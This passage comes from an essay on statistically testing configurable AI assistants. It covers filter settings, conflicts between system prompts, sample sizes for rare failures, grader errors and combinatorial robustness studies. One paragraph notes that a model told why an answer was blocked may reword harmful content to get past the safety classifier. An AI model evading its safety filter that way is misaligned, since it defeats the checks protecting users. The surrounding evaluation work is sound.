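The solver would return a configuration with teen mode and persona both on and a lenient value in the persona's file. Up to 512 deployable configurations have this fault. Swapping the last two steps fixes it. The formula then has no solution, which proves that the filter is at High in every configuration with teen mode on, whatever the persona's file contains. A covering array can't prove this, because each new persona would be a new value to test. The same kind of query would show the effect of Microsoft's rule that an agent's guardrail replaces the model's, even when the agent's is more lenient.

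Such a proof covers only the filter's position. It doesn't show that the filter catches everything unsuitable for a teenager, because the classifier behind it is a trained model whose mistakes can't be deduced from the code that sets the threshold.

SPLat's idea also helps with the filters if they act only on the finished answer, because the evaluator can then rescore stored responses for any filter strength. The evaluator therefore needs only one set of responses for each valid combination of switches. The assistant has 48 such combinations, so at 2,500 responses each, the evaluator collects 120,000 responses instead of 23 million.

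The assistant's filters also scan web pages and program output, so the shortcut is exact only for the 12 switch combinations with browsing and code execution off. These account for 2,304 configurations, a quarter of the total. The test also has to fix what is in memory, since a blocked answer could change what the assistant remembers. With browsing on, the evaluator can record the rating of each page the assistant opens. If every deployable filter strength would have let every page through, the run is valid for all those strengths. If Medium and High would have removed a page that Off and Low would have kept, the evaluator needs a second run for Medium and High, starting from that point without the page.

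This doesn't work for switches that add text to the model's input. Teen mode, medical mode and persona put instructions in front of every request, so even a test that asks for the capital of France reads these settings. Turning browsing on typically adds a description of the browsing tool, even if the model never uses it. Nearly every test of the assistant therefore resembles SPLat's GCC tests rather than the Groupon tests that read no settings.

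### When the loosest filter is the worst case

The filters have another useful property, which is that their strengths come in order. A fixed response that passes a stricter filter also passes a looser one. Since a response has to pass all four filters, the same holds when several of them become looser at once. Write D(s) for the set of responses delivered when the filters have the strengths s. If s′ is at least as strict as s for every filter, then

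D(s′) ⊆ D(s).

Every harmful response that gets through at s′ also gets through at s. For any combination of switches, the evaluator can therefore set the filters as loosely as the product allows and count the harmful responses that get through. No other combination of filter strengths will let through more from the same set of responses. With teen mode off, one test gives an upper limit for all 256 combinations of filter strengths. With teen mode on, the loosest combination the product allows has the sexual-content filter at High and the other three off.

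The order reverses for over-blocking (blocking harmless responses), where the worst case is all four filters at High. Suppose 40 harmful responses out of the 2,500 get through with all the filters off, and the filters block 300 harmless responses when all are at High. Every combination in between then lets through at most 40 harmful responses and blocks at most 300 harmless ones. An evaluator who tested only the loosest combination would learn only the first limit.

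In research on product lines, Thüm and colleagues describe work by Cordy and others on "conservative" features, which never remove behaviour from a program. Some properties that hold without such a feature must still hold with it, so a checker can skip products with the feature when checking those properties. A filter that only blocks does the opposite, since it removes behaviour and adds none.

The argument holds only if the filter either blocks a response completely or leaves it unchanged. Some assistants show the answer while the model is still writing it, and a filter may cut it off partway through. A strict filter could then show the user a painkiller dose but cut the advice to call a doctor, which a looser filter would have let through.

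Retries also break it. Suppose that on each attempt the model has a 50% chance of writing a harmless but graphic answer, a 40% chance of writing a safe refusal, and a 10% chance of writing something harmful in such mild language that the classifier misses it. A loose filter lets everything through, so 10% of the delivered answers are harmful. A strict filter blocks the graphic answers, and the assistant tries again until something passes. Only the refusals and the mildly worded harmful answers can pass, in a ratio of four to one, so 20% of the delivered answers are harmful, twice the share under the loose filter.

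A weaker limit still holds if the number of attempts is fixed and the model gets no information from the blocks. A harmful answer comes from one of the attempts, so with n attempts its probability is at most n times the probability for a single attempt. This limit fails if the assistant tells the model why an attempt was blocked, because the model may then reword the same harmful content to get past the classifier. In that case, the evaluator has to test the filter strengths as ordinary settings.

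### Looking for conflicts in written instructions

A written policy has no presence conditions that a solver can use inside the model, and its versions have no order that makes one of them the worst case. Jiang and colleagues found that stricter wording doesn't always catch more. Testers can still inspect the text, and contradictions in it are worth finding before running any tests.

*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) did this for the system prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Mason divided Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each with its subject and whether it required, forbade, recommended or explained something. Five rules described possible problems between two blocks, such as one requiring what the other forbids.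 Checking every block against every other under all five rules would take about 15,680 evaluations, but most blocks concern unrelated subjects, so 100 to 200 pairs were worth examining.

The analysis found 21 problems. Thirteen were instructions repeated in slightly different words, two left the order of priority unclear, and two involved unstated dependencies. The other four were direct contradictions. For example, one part of the prompt told the model to "ALWAYS" use its to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving and submitting code told it to "NEVER" use that tool. Mason judged that simple checks of subject and wording could have found 20 of the 21 without a language model.

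Rules find only the problems someone has thought of, so Mason also had a series of language models read each prompt and note anything interesting. Each model received the earlier notes and had to look for something new. This produced 152 findings across the three prompts and cost $0.27 in API fees, not counting one model that Mason used through a subscription.

The analysis was inexpensive, but the evidence for its results is limited. In a corrected version from October 2026, Mason says that nobody recorded whether each of the 152 findings was a real problem, so the share that are real is unknown. The 21 problems were labelled by hand, and nobody independently checked them either. The search was also probably incomplete. For Claude Code, Mason continued until three models in a row had advised stopping, and the second and third of these together added 22 findings. For the other two agents,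 the search ended as soon as one model advised stopping.

Arbiter also doesn't account for a product's different configurations. Google assembles Gemini CLI's prompt from sections that switches turn on or off, and Mason examined the version with all of them on. That misses any text that appears only when a switch is off, and it could report conflicts between sections that never appear together. An evaluator could solve both problems by labelling each block of the assistant's instructions with its presence condition, meaning the settings that include it. They could then look for conflicting pairs and have a solver discard the pairs that can't occur together. A clash between teen mode and medical mode wouldn't matter, because no deployable configuration contains both. But medical mode's instruction to add a crisis line clashes with the fitness coach's instruction never to send people to outside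 services, and 2,048 configurations contain both. This check would have flagged that conflict without generating any responses.

The analysis wouldn't have shown that the assistant gives an unsafe answer. A model might follow the medical instruction every time, which would make the conflict harmless, or it might follow it only most of the time. Even Claude Code's direct contradictions can be read sensibly if the ban is treated as an exception to the general rule. Mason calls these contradictions critical because the model has to break one instruction or the other, but he didn't run the agent to see what it did.

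Whether one of the Gemini CLI findings is correct depends on code outside the prompt. When a conversation gets too long, the agent writes a summary in a fixed format, which has no place for preferences the user has asked it to remember. Mason concludes that the preferences are certain to be lost and treats a bug report from Google as confirmation. But Google's report concerned summaries that got stuck in an endless loop, and the fix didn't mention preferences. Another part of the program may supply the preferences again, and we can't tell from the prompt whether it does.

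There is some evidence that flawed instructions affect behaviour. Mason cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files written by language models made coding agents less successful and 20 to 23% more expensive to run. However, the experiment tested whole files and didn't isolate the effect of contradictions. Failures can also arise without any contradiction, for instance when a model asked to be brief omits a warning. An evaluator can therefore use a list of conflicting blocks to decide which combinations to test first, but the absence of a listed conflict doesn't justify skipping a combination.

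## Measuring a configuration whose failures are occasional

An evaluator can read the instructions to see which combinations look risky, but has to run a combination to find out how often it fails. If the fitness coach leaves out the crisis line in one medical answer out of twenty, a single run can't show whether that configuration passes. The evaluator can only estimate its failure rate, the share of responses that fail, because the model answers differently each time, the test prompts are a small sample of what users might type, and the grader makes mistakes. A covering array can therefore include a pair of values and still give it almost no chance to fail.

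### How many clean responses are enough

If a fraction r of responses fail and the responses are independent, the chance that n responses all pass is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If a configuration's true failure rate is 0.5%, a sample of 500 responses will contain no failures about 8% of the time. An evaluator who tested 20 such configurations, with 500 responses each, would expect one or two of them to show no failures.

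To rule out a failure rate of r with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough responses that a configuration with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. That takes roughly 3/r responses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean responses, one configuration | Clean responses for each of 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
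| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,196 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

The last column gives the sample sizes for an evaluator who wants to be 95% confident about all 20 configurations together. With the sample sizes in the middle column, 20 configurations with failure rates exactly at the limit would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false pass. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by 20 corrects this but doubles the responses needed per configuration, to about 6,000 for a limit of 0.1%. This number grows slowly as configurations are added. The evaluator would have to test all 9,216 deployable configurations of the ten-setting assistant to be confident about them all, with about 12,100 responses for each.

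If one response fails, ruling out a 0.1% failure rate for a configuration takes about 4,740 responses instead of 2,995. The evaluator has to choose the number beforehand, because someone who keeps adding responses after each failure until the result looks good enough will accept bad configurations more than 5% of the time.

### Why repeats can't replace new prompts

The assistant's 2,500 responses per configuration come from 500 prompts with five responses each. How informative they are depends on how the failures are spread over prompts. The next table gives the chance that a test finds no failures in each of three configurations with a failure rate of 0.5%.

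| How the failures are spread | 500 prompts, once each | 500 prompts, five times each | 2,500 prompts, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.5% of the time | 8% | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| One prompt in 50 fails a quarter of the time | 8% | 0.05% | 0.0004% |
| One prompt in 200 always fails | 8% | 8% | 0.0004% |

In the last row, the repeats are useless, because a prompt that passes once will pass every time. New prompts work equally well in all three cases, and an evaluator doesn't know in advance which case applies.

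When no response fails, the number of prompts alone gives a safe upper bound on the failure rate. If all five responses to each of the 500 prompts pass, the failure rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, however failures are spread across prompts. Treating the 2,500 responses as independent would give a bound of 0.12%, which could be five times too low.

When some responses fail, the remedy is to average the scores for each prompt and calculate the uncertainty from those averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this and treats the prompts as a random draw from an unlimited, unseen population. Suppose 25 of the 2,500 responses fail, a rate of 1%. The 95% interval would run from about 0.6% to 1.5% if the failures were independent, but from about 0.3% to 2.3% if they came from five prompts that each failed all five times.

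Miller's formula for the variance of the estimated rate separates the two sources of chance:

variance = (V + S/K) / n.

Here n is the number of prompts and K the number of responses to each. V measures how much the failure probability differs between prompts, and S measures how much responses to the same prompt vary, averaged over prompts. More responses per prompt reduce only the S/K term, while more prompts reduce the whole variance. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second response to each question cuts the variance by a third, and further responses can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

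Survey statisticians express the same loss as a *design effect*, the number by which to divide the sample size. *GYROval* (2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 2,500 responses are worth about 833 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that, for two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, a pair of answers to the same item was worth at most 1.07 independent answers in several conditions. Those were judgement tasks, and safety failures may be less consistent. An evaluator can estimate the correlation for safety failures from a pilot run.

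Prompts can also be near-copies of each other. If someone writes 50 prompts and has a model paraphrase each one ten ways, only the 50 groups count as independent. Miller measured the effect of such grouping on standard tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the test was only about a ninth as informative as its length suggested. On MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into many languages, the ratio was 1.88. *GYROval* puts the minimum for correcting the standard error this way at about 50 groups, because with fewer the corrected figure tends to understate the uncertainty.

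This doesn't apply if the evaluator only cares about the 500 prompts themselves. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. For the fixed set, V drops out and only repeats add precision. A supplier who has promised a school that 40 particular prompts will never get a bad answer should repeat those 40 many times. A claim about what pupils will type needs new prompts from a source that resembles real pupil use. Even then, the claim won't cover a pupil who deliberately searches for a prompt that fails, because that pupil's prompts aren't drawn at random.

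### Settings that matter only for some prompts

Medical mode makes little difference when a user asks for a poem, and memory makes none in a first conversation. If 4% of the 500 prompts are clinical, only 20 prompts test medical mode in each configuration. Suppose medical mode and persona together cause one clinical answer in ten to fail. All 20 clinical prompts, answered once each, would still pass 12% of the time. Even if they all passed, that would only show that fewer than 14% of clinical prompts fail in that configuration, although the record would list 500 prompts and mark the pair as covered.

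The evaluator can test each setting on prompts chosen to engage it. A set of 250 clinical prompts and 250 others gives a much better measurement of medical mode, but it doesn't resemble real use, so the two groups need separate failure rates. If five of the clinical prompts fail and none of the others do, the failure rate is 2% on clinical prompts and 1% across the whole set. If clinical questions make up 4% of real traffic, the estimated failure rate for users is 4% of 2%, or 0.08%. The results should include both the 2% and the 0.08%, because a customer who runs a health service will care about the clinical rate.

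Some prompts can't run in some configurations at all. A test of the browsing tool needs browsing on, so scheduling it with browsing off adds nothing. Yilmaz, Fouché and colleagues describe arrays that take this into account in *Moving Forward with Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. In their example, running three test cases on each of the nine configurations in an ordinary pairwise array makes 27 runs, but three of these are impossible because of what the test cases require. Their *test case-aware* array drops those three runs and adds four configurations with one run each. With 28 runs on 13 configurations, every test case runs with every pair of values it can run with. For the assistant, each group of prompts would take the place of a test case.

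This leaves the question of how to divide a budget between prompts and repeats. Let c be the cost of writing and checking a new prompt, measured in responses, and let M be the number of configurations that will use it. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

K = √(cS / MV).

In the middle row of the earlier table, one prompt in 50 fails a quarter of the time, and S is about three times V. If a new prompt costs as much as ten responses and only one configuration uses it, the best number of repeats is between five and six. If 17 configurations share the prompt, its cost is spread over all of them and the best number falls to one or two. Even then, it rises to about four if a prompt costs as much as 100 responses. Most evaluators who test an array should therefore write more prompts and repeat them less, though they still need some repeats in a pilot run to estimate S and V.

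Sharing prompts between configurations also lets us compare them prompt by prompt, which removes much of the noise because two configurations tend to do badly on the same prompts. In an example of Miller's where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. For more than two configurations, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea with a model that has one term for each system and one for each group of related questions.

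But using the same prompts in every row makes rare failures easier to miss. Medical mode and persona are on together in three rows of the assistant's 17-row array. Suppose the combination fails on one prompt in 200. If all three rows use the same 500 prompts, there is an 8% chance that none of them triggers the failure, and repeating them doesn't reduce it. If each row uses 500 different prompts, the chance falls to 0.05%. A sensible compromise is to use one set of prompts in every row for comparisons, and to add a different set to each row for finding failures.

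### What a strict filter hides

A strict output filter can hide what the model does, much as one software error can hide another. Testers call this *masking*. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore count a failed test as covering none of the combinations in its configuration. A test with the help option on also covers almost nothing in the many programs that print a menu and exit.

Suppose that when teen mode and code execution are both on, the assistant sometimes puts self-harm instructions in a program's comments. The self-harm filter catches them at Low, Medium and High. In the 17-row array, teen mode and code execution are both on in rows 13 and 14, where the filter is set to High and Low. Users would receive nothing harmful in either configuration, so both rows pass. The failure reaches users only when the filter is Off, and the array includes none of the 128 deployable configurations that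 combine that setting with teen mode and code execution.

If an evaluator grades only the filtered response that users receive, this failure involves three settings, and a pairwise array might not include that combination. Grading the response before the filter as well can reveal the failure with only two of those settings, a combination that any pairwise array must include and that both rows contain. The evaluator still needs enough suitable prompts to trigger the failure.

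Suppliers already make this possible. Amazon Bedrock, for example, has a "detect mode" that reports harmful text without blocking it. In a sample record from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a violence filter set to High detects violence with low confidence and lets the text through. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* also lists a field for the model's output. An evaluator should use detect mode for prompts as well as responses, because a blocked prompt produces no response to grade.

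Each response then gets two grades, one for what the model wrote and one for what the user would have received. A harmful answer that the filter stops counts against the model but not against the product. It is still worth recording, because another customer may run the same model with a weaker filter. Having both grades also makes it easier to tell whether the filter over-blocked or the model refused.

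Detect mode also lets through web pages that a blocking filter would have removed, so the evaluator still needs some runs with blocking turned on to measure what users of that configuration would get.

Without access to the unfiltered text, testers can look for other configurations that contain the hidden pairs. Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues automated this as a loop in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing* (2014). Their program runs the tests, finds failures that may have hidden other behaviour, and identifies settings that may have caused them. It then builds new configurations that contain the hidden combinations without the suspected causes. They found masking in both open-source systems they studied, and the loop worked around it.

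Sometimes no such configuration exists. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) defines the case in which a product's constraints allow one combination to appear only alongside another that could hide it. In the assistant, for example, teen mode always comes with the sexual-content filter at High, so no deployable row shows what teen mode's instructions do to sexual content without that filter. Customers can't run such a row either, so the delivered failure rate is the one that affects them. But if the supplier later relaxes the rule, only the unfiltered responses will show what to expect.

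### When the grader's mistakes depend on the configuration

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It catches only a share s of the real failures, and it wrongly flags a share a of the good answers. If the true failure rate is r, the measured rate is

rs + (1 − r)a.

If s and a are the same in every configuration, the measured difference between two configurations is s − a times the true difference, so the grader shrinks real differences but doesn't create false ones. It can create false ones when its accuracy depends on the settings. In the next table, the true failure rate is 2% in all four configurations, and the grader catches 90% of failures in each. But it often mistakes cheerful medical answers for unsafe ones, even when they include the crisis line.

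| Medical mode | Persona | True failure rate | Good answers wrongly flagged | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 2% | 1% | 2.8% |
| on | – | 2% | 1% | 2.8% |
| – | on | 2% | 1% | 2.8% |
| on | on | 2% | 6% | 7.7% |

This looks exactly like an interaction failure, because neither setting alone changes the measured rate but together they nearly triple it. Collecting more responses would only make the false result look more certain. Grader errors can also hide a real interaction. If the true rate with both settings on were 8%, but the grader caught only a fifth of those failures and wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, the measured rate would be 2.5% and the interaction would not show up.

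Solving the formula for r gives a standard correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes for failure rates:

r = (measured rate − a) / (s − a).

The evaluator estimates s and a from responses that people have labelled, and the corrected rate depends on which configurations those responses come from. If they come from the first three in the table, the correction only changes the 7.7% to 7.5%, so the false interaction still appears. The correction gives the right answer, 2%, when the labelled responses come from the fourth.

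Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model it is grading. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The value of s − a, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, reusing one model's correction for the other led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler compared different models, not different settings of one model, but a persona that changes the length and tone of every answer could plausibly have a similar effect. Each written policy and persona therefore needs some labels of its own.

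A few labels aren't enough, though. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the grader's error rate ranged from 2% on a film catalogue to 22% on Amazon products. The film catalogue had only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. The people labelling the answers could also see the grader's verdict, which, according to the paper, may have biased their labels towards it. Evaluators can avoid this by hiding the verdict from the labellers.

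When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms and missed failures need different treatment. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will produce about eleven false alarms for every real failure it catches. People can sort these out by reading everything it flags. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among thousands of answers that nobody reads. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and warns that a near-zero rate from such a grader gives no information about the true rate. If the evaluator knows that a grader catches a fifth of failures, 3,000 responses without a flag can rule out a failure rate of 0.5%, but ruling out 0.1% would take 15,000.

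An inexpensive way to check the grader is to plant failures. An evaluator could take 50 good answers from the configuration with medical mode and persona on, delete the crisis line and the advice to call a doctor, and count how many the grader flags. If it flags all 50, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of failures of that kind. Natural failures may be less obvious than planted ones, so this test probably overestimates how many of them the grader catches.

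The final uncertainty should include both the choice of prompts and the grader's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation, in a comparison of reviews of scientific papers. With prompts in place of papers, the steps are:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Keep all the responses to each one.
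2. Calculate the measured failure rate for this new set.
3. Draw new values of s and a at random, to reflect how few labels they came from.
4. Apply the correction, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.

The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method fails when the grader has flagged nothing, because no redrawn set will contain a flag either. The evaluator then has to go back to counting clean prompts.

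A grader also needs the policy in force, which is why Zhang and colleagues showed theirs the customer's policy. Without it, a grader applying a ban on drug doses would fail every correct dosing answer in medical mode, making that mode look dangerous. Grading by the wrong policy can also hide an interaction between settings. If a game studio's persona permits gory fights but teen mode forbids them, a grader given only the persona's rules will pass a gory answer to a 14-year-old. The evaluator therefore has to work out what the combined settings permit before giving the rules to the grader, and where the written policies contradict each other, someone has to decide which takes precedence.

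### StepCOPS: a guarantee for 24 configurations

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a procedure for choosing one configuration from a fixed pool. The pool had 24 configurations, made by crossing six small open models with two system prompts (one neutral, one safety-aware) and two levels of output randomness. Three grading models scored every response from 0 to 100. The final score was the median of the three, with a deduction when the graders disagreed.

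The procedure looks at the worst tenth of each configuration's scores instead of the average, and it works like this:

1. Run all 24 configurations on 4,000 prompts. For each one, propose a floor, meaning a score that 92.5% of its responses reach.
2. Run them on 2,500 fresh prompts and count how many responses fall below the floor.
3. Test whether the count is low enough to rule out that 10% or more of all responses fall below it.
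4. Adjust for the number of configurations, and keep the floors that pass.
5. Choose the configuration with the highest remaining floor, or none if no floor is high enough.

The fresh prompts are essential, because a floor would look too good on the prompts that suggested it. The adjustment in step 4 is Holm's method, a less wasteful version of dividing 5% by the number of configurations. It holds the strongest result to 5%/24, the next to 5%/23, and so on, and stops at the first that misses its limit. In the paper's worked example, plain division certifies nine floors. Holm's method certifies a tenth, and that tenth configuration has the highest floor of all, 62.4. (Holm's method wouldn't lower the 6,000 responses needed for each of 20 equally tested, equally clean configurations, because the first of them still has to meet the strictest limit.)

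The procedure guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, every certified floor is correct, including the chosen configuration's. The prompts must be drawn independently, but the configurations' scores on one prompt can be related in any way, so all 24 can be tested on the same prompts. Over 500 repetitions, the chosen configuration's floor was correct 96.4% of the time, and the procedure declined to choose 2.4% of the time.

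The results also show that an average can be misleading. The configuration with the best mean score, 82.4, came 18th when Shihab and colleagues ranked the pool by 10th-percentile score. The configuration that StepCOPS chose came sixth by mean and second by 10th percentile.

The main limitation for safety work is that a floor of 62.4 allows up to 10% of responses to score lower, by any amount, so one answer in twenty could be a serious failure. Even if no response failed in any of the 24 configurations, Shihab and colleagues' 2,500 fresh prompts would only rule out failure rates above about 0.25%. Ruling out lower rates would take more prompts, and each repetition already takes 156,000 responses.

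The guarantee also applies to the graders' score, not to harm, as Shihab and colleagues stress. Their panel of graders had a false-pass rate of 5.3% when checked against the benchmarks' own failure labels. Rewording a refusal without changing its meaning moved the panel's score by more than 20 points in 8.9% of cases. The guarantee covers only configurations that they ran, so it does not extend to a 25th, even if its model, system prompt and level of randomness all appear in the pool.

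### AgentAssay: testing again after an update

An evaluator who has measured a configuration must repeat the measurement when the supplier changes the model. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool for such repeat tests of AI agents. Its most useful idea is a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the confidence interval for the pass rate includes the required level. A configuration passes if the whole interval lies above that level and fails if the whole interval lies below it. With a required pass rate of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs, but 200 runs are enough to pass. The method is meant to ensure that an agent below the required level passes at most 5% of the time, provided that the runs are independent.

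The tool can save runs by using a *sequential test*. After every run, it updates a score that compares how well the results fit an acceptable agent with how well they fit one that has become worse by a stated amount. It stops once the score is decisive. In experiments with four models, this took 22 runs instead of a fixed 100.

The experiment behind that saving measured only how quickly the test accepts an agent with no observed failures, because every agent passed every run and the test stopped after 22 runs each time. Twenty-two runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 12%. No stopping rule can rule out rare failures in so few runs, because a configuration that fails 0.1% of the time still has a 5% chance of producing 2,994 responses in a row without a failure. Early stopping mainly saves work on configurations that are clearly bad.

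Bhardwaj also compares "fingerprints" of each run, such as the number of steps, the tools used and the length of the output. The paper reports that this detected changes 86% of the time, against 0% for pass-or-fail testing. But the pass rate hadn't dropped, so pass-or-fail testing had nothing to detect, and Bhardwaj hadn't yet run the experiments with deliberately damaged agents. The results don't show how many of the detected changes mattered or how many were false alarms. The paper also gives the full system's detection rate as 94% in one place and 98% in another. A changed fingerprint may be a good reason to retest a configuration after an update, but comparing fingerprints can't replace the test, because an answer that omits the crisis line may take the same number of steps and be nearly the same length as one that includes it.

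## Experiments on whether models behave predictably in untested combinations

Most known software failures require only a few conditions to occur together. Evidence on whether the same is true of AI models comes from experiments that damage a model's input in several ways at once, or switch parts of a written policy on and off.

### Wrong answers that no single change produces

The largest of these experiments, *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), tested models that answer questions about pictures. It took 1,500 questions with known answers and damaged the picture, the text of the question, or both. The five picture changes were blur, added noise, compression, altered brightness and altered contrast. The five text changes were typing slips, letters swapped for neighbouring keys, odd spacing, odd capitals, and the misreadings that scanning software makes ("offlclal" for "official"). Each change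 had four strengths, so every question had one original version, 20 with only the picture changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both changed. Four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters answered all 441 versions of each question, producing 2.6 million responses.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few scanning errors. With both changes it answered "Brown".

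To find out how common this is, Wan and Wang took the questions that a model got right in the original version and in all 40 versions with a single change. They then checked the 400 combinations. The last four columns of the next table show the share of affected questions that a tester would find with 25 combined tests per question, depending on how the tester chooses the tests.

| Model | Questions that passed every single change | Failed in some combination | Random tests | Pairwise arrays | Strongest changes first | Order learned from other models |
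|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21% | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

For the two Qwen models, more than a quarter of the questions that looked safe failed in at least one combination. Yet only about 0.5% of the combined tests failed, because an affected question typically failed in six or seven of its 400 combinations. Reporting only the average failure rate would hide how many questions were affected.

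The 26% and 29% depend on how many combinations Wan and Wang tried, since one failure in 400 counts a question as affected. With three kinds of picture change and three kinds of text change, which make 144 combinations, the average falls to about 15%. The failures are mostly real. About 90% of them failed again when rerun, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes failed when rerun. Wan and Wang also reviewed 71 failures where a single grading mistake would have mattered most, and upheld 57.

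The learned order ranks the 400 combinations by how often they broke the other three models on different pictures. It beat the strongest-first order by 11 to 15 percentage points for LLaVA and the Qwen models, but its five-point gain for BLIP-2 could be due to chance. The learned order requires few new responses only if the other models' results are already available. Collecting those results would take between 327,000 and 420,000 responses, whereas screening 300 questions on the new model and running the 25 combined tests takes about 13,000 or fewer.

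### Why the pairwise arrays missed so much

Wan and Wang's arrays describe each combination with four settings: the kind of picture change, the strength of that change, the kind of text change, and the strength of that change. With five kinds of picture change and five kinds of text change, 25 rows can cover all pairs of values. But a failure may occur only with particular values of all four settings, such as a light blur with moderate scanning errors.

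Only one test in the array combines blur with scanning errors, and it uses one of 16 possible pairs of strengths. If a question fails at four of those pairs, a randomly chosen array has a 25% chance of detecting the failure, compared with 23% for 25 random tests. The array has a clear advantage only when the strengths hardly matter. If the question fails at all 16 pairs, the array would always detect the failure, while random tests would detect it about 65% of the time.

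We can also describe the same failures using only two settings, one for the whole picture change and one for the whole text change, each with 20 values. Every failure then involves exactly two settings, so a pairwise array is guaranteed to catch it, but that array has 20 × 20 = 400 rows, which is every possible combination. The number of settings involved in a failure therefore depends on how the tester defines the settings as well as on the model.

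In the ten-setting assistant, the fitness coach's unsafe answer involves two settings because persona is a single switch. If the supplier replaced it with separate switches for short answers, staying in character and avoiding referrals, the same failure might involve three or four settings. The array would then test smaller pieces of the persona, but pairwise coverage would no longer guarantee that it included the combination that causes the failure.

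For every model, testing the strongest changes first worked better than even the best of the 64 arrays that Wan and Wang tried. Still, of the questions that passed all 25 combinations with both changes at full strength, 14% failed in at least one other combination for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL. Running all 100 combinations in which the two changes were equally strong reduced these figures to 8% and 7%.

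Full strength isn't the worst case here because a stronger text change can alter different letters, and a stronger brightness change can darken a picture that the weaker one lightened. In this way, the changes are more like reworded policies than filter thresholds.

I would be cautious about carrying the percentages over to safety settings.

Unlike teen mode and medical mode, noise isn't supposed to change the right answer. The models were also small and answered short factual questions. Above all, each test combined one picture change with one text change, so the experiment can't show how often failures require three or more changes.

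### Averages are easier to predict than individual failures

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's accuracy under three or four simultaneous changes from tests with only one or two. Their five models recognised handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs, objects in street scenes, and pairs of questions with the same meaning.

For each model they chose three kinds of change, such as brightness, zoom and blur. Each change could be absent or have one of five strengths, which gives 6³ = 216 tests. One test has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three.

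The simplest way to predict accuracy under several changes is to multiply the accuracies measured under each change alone. If those are 90%, 80% and 70%, and the changes act independently, accuracy should be 72% under the first two together and 50.4% under all three. When the changes aren't independent, the results for pairs will differ from these products. Arif and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a statistical predictor made of many decision trees, on the 91 tests with at most two changes and used it to predict the results of the other 125.

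Over 90% of the 216 predictions were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy. That figure includes the 91 tests used in training, so as many as one in six of the predictions for the other combinations could have been further off. For the 27 tests in which all three changes were fairly strong, the error in the average accuracy was at most 10.9 points. The method also worked with four kinds of change. Training on the 171 of 1,296 tests with two changes or fewer predicted the rest better than training on 171 tests chosen at random.

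So single changes and pairs carry most of the information about *average* accuracy, at least for these five models. This is compatible with Wan and Wang's Qwen results, where about one in 200 combined tests failed on questions that had passed each change on its own. A predictor that is off by only one percentage point could miss all of those failures and still look excellent.

Predictors trained this way also cannot learn about failures that require three changes, because none of their training tests contains that many. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their tool may go wrong in such cases, and suggest running a modest number of three-change tests to check.

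### Reordering the parts of a prompt

Prompts raise a problem that ordinary settings don't, because their parts come in some order. A *sequence covering array* is a list of orderings in which every few items appear in every possible relative order. For four answer options, there are 24 orderings, but six are enough to put any three options in all six relative orders:

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB.

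Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used this list in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025) to reorder the options of multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. They knew of only two earlier uses of combinatorial testing on language models, one that swapped words for synonyms and one that varied medical prompts.

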